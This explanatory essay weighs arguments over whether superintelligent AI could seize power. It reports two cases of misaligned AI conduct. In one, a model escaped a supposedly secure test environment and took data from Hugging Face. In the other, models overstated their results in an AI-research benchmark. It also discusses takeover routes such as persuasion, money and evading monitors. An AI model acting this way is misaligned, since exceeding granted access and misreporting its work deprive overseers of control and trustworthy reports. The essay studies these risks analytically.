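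Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single machine could then do that job alone. Yudkowsky answers with a chess game that Kasparov won in 1999 against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. A crowd is less intelligent than its members' combined brainpower would suggest, partly because people can share ideas only as fast as they can talk or type. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, so most of its members add very little. The thousands of people who build an airliner do different jobs at once, which lets them make something Kasparov couldn't have built by himself.

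### Loyal machines

Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that people would face a hostile AI alone. In the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, he argues that we will always use better AI to improve ourselves, so a hostile AI would have to outwit people together with all the AI still working for them. He expects this combination to beat either people or machines alone. His example was chess, where teams of people and computers were the best players at the time.

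The example is out of date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptical about superintelligence, but they concede in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the human in such a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". Prescott's argument still works if the people add nothing, as long as the machines on our side are about as good as the hostile one.

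Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that if we are worried about malevolent AI, the answer is benevolent AI. A system that could design a deadly virus, he says, could also help us develop a vaccine against it.

This assumes that we can tell which machines are loyal, and many people who fear AI doubt that we can. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model and uses some of them to monitor the others, a fault in the model's training may affect the monitors too. Using a different company's model as the monitor would help, as long as the two companies didn't make the same mistake.

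Defence also has to be quick enough, and here the objection to thinkism counts against Kaplan. However fast a machine designs a vaccine, people have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions, while a virus spreads by itself. The attacker would have needed experiments too, but could have finished them before anyone knew there was a threat.

### Why physicists don't run the world

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. We can change the planet's climate and our prehistoric ancestors couldn't, although our brains are hardly different from theirs. We have more power because of our knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

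The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He then realised that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists are better than politicians at abstract reasoning, but they don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

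Stalin isn't a good counterexample to a definition like Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence depends on how well an agent would do in many different environments. He achieved his goals from one extremely favourable position, and he might have run a physics laboratory very badly. But Patel's main point still holds. If a position can give someone that much power, we can't infer from a machine's ability alone that it will have any power.

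People who fear AI usually argue that it does by comparing us with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet their survival now depends largely on what we decide to do with their forests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that our tools explain this, but chimpanzees lived among the same stones, plants and metals for as long as we did. Knowledge and tools build up only among creatures that can learn what others have discovered, improve it and teach it to their young. This shared thinking gave humans a control over other species that no individual brain could have achieved.

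Patel notices the same difference between individuals and groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a country with many people like him was able to build an empire. A single brilliant machine might do no better than Trevithick did. But its owner can copy it, so it can be in thousands of places at once. Each copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas every human child has to start from the beginning. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that thousands of such copies could pursue a common goal in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. The copies might not have a common goal, though, since two of them could be working for rival companies.

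Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to out-think us all. In that case, machines could gain a lot of power without tricking anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, and want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They recommend, for example, that a system have access only to what its job requires and shut down automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They admit that having a person approve every action rarely works, because either the person starts approving everything without looking or a less careful competitor wins. Instead, they expect careless companies to lose out in the market, as happened with self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo outlasted its more reckless rivals. But they admit that this didn't happen with social media, because harm is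 much harder to trace to a news feed than to a car. We may therefore give AI the most power in the areas where we are slowest to notice the harm.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the argument that we could take power back from a superintelligence. It would depend on us for electricity and chips, it couldn't use weapons unless someone gave it access, and we could always switch it off. They reply that it would probably get around these obstacles, for instance by making money on the financial markets or persuading people to help it. After all, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes excellent planning and social skills.

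That reply is correct about anything that meets the definition, but it doesn't establish whether a machine that is excellent at mathematics will also be excellent at persuasion. To find that out, we need to test machines against people or on people.

### Changing voters' minds

The largest tests of persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They asked 19 language models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues. The models moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by 15.9 points. More than a third of the effect remained when the researchers contacted some participants a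 month later.

Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims presented as facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

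In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues used chatbots to argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

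A few points could decide a close election, so this is a kind of power. But it falls far short of outwitting someone who is on guard. The participants had agreed to the conversation, nobody was arguing the other side, and they lost nothing by choosing a different number on a scale. The models also seem to have succeeded by producing a lot of information quickly rather than by understanding the people they talked to.

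Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar complaint about earlier experiments, in which one of the larger sacrifices was giving a £20 bonus to charity. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The political experiments don't test this prediction. To test it, researchers would need to compare models with skilled human persuaders, using participants who would lose something if persuaded.

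### Seeing what comes next

An opponent that can predict what we will do has an advantage, even if it can't change our minds. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

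| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that we can learn almost nothing from it about which team is better. If they were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 93 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so individual professionals still have an edge. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

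Other comparisons point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though the institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models still couldn't compete with the best people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that they are now close. (He has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

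AI systems finished first and second in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, AFP reported in October. No AI had won it before. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in every such contest.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance decides so much in politics that good human forecasters are already near the limit, just as nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time. The tie fits their prediction, but we would also see a tie if machines were about to overtake people. The bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the following spring, and then about one more. If their score stays near zero for several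 seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the limit.

A good forecast also doesn't always give power, since someone who correctly expects an invasion may have no way to stop it. But a machine that only equals our best forecasters could still be useful to an attacker, because it could answer thousands of questions in the time a person takes to answer one.

### Breaking into computers

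Hacking comes closer to turning thought directly into power. Patel is right that a general needs soldiers to trust and obey her, but anyone who finds a way past a computer's defences can control it without any authority, and that computer may control money or machinery.

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it considered the model far better at hacking than earlier ones. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws in practice.

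Kaplan is unimpressed by reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws. He suspects that many were the same flaw in different forms, and thinks the same system could probably fix them almost as quickly as it found them. Even if so, a fix doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it, and an attacker may need only one computer without it. He also attributes the result to fast and systematic search rather than anything like superintelligence. That may well be right, but flaws found by search could still let an attacker destroy a hospital's records.

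Kaplan describes another case that bears on whether limiting a machine's access limits its power. OpenAI switched off some of a model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. The model got out of a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet and took information from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Kaplan points out that the model then finished its task and reported the results, so the case isn't evidence that it had its own ambitions. But it did gain access that nobody had meant to give it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws.

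### Finishing the job

Persuading someone or breaking through computer defences can take minutes, but lasting power usually also takes a great deal of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on some of this work. It gives them real freelance projects that someone paid a professional to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

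That is a large improvement in thirteen months, though the model still fell short on more than half of the projects. A person can also do these projects alone at a computer, for a client who has already said what she wants. They don't involve winning over a suspicious official, keeping a workforce together or repairing a power station, so a high score would be weak evidence that a machine could do those things.

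The other limit concerns Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines to be good at improving machines. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of this, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain, respectively. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

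This gives some support to Kelly's argument that inventing better minds takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence. The models had computers to run experiments on, but lacked either good ideas about what to try or the judgement to recognise what had worked. But this is only one task, and models have recently had very good ideas in mathematics, where wrong answers are easier to detect.

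Chollet predicted in 2017 that bottlenecks would keep any self-improving system to roughly steady progress. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people look for ways around them. He broadly agreed that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single machine. Bureaucracy can't explain the result of the Epoch AI test, though, because the test didn't involve any.

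Unreliable work would be a serious handicap in any long plan to take power. Suppose a plan has five steps and a machine has a 41.3 per cent chance of completing each one, a figure taken from the freelance projects only for illustration. The chance that all five succeed is 0.413^5, or about 1.2 per cent. If a hundred copies of the machine each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 per cent. But that assumes nobody learns from the failed attempts. After Hugging Face noticed one intrusion, for example, the next machine to try the same flaw would have found it closed.
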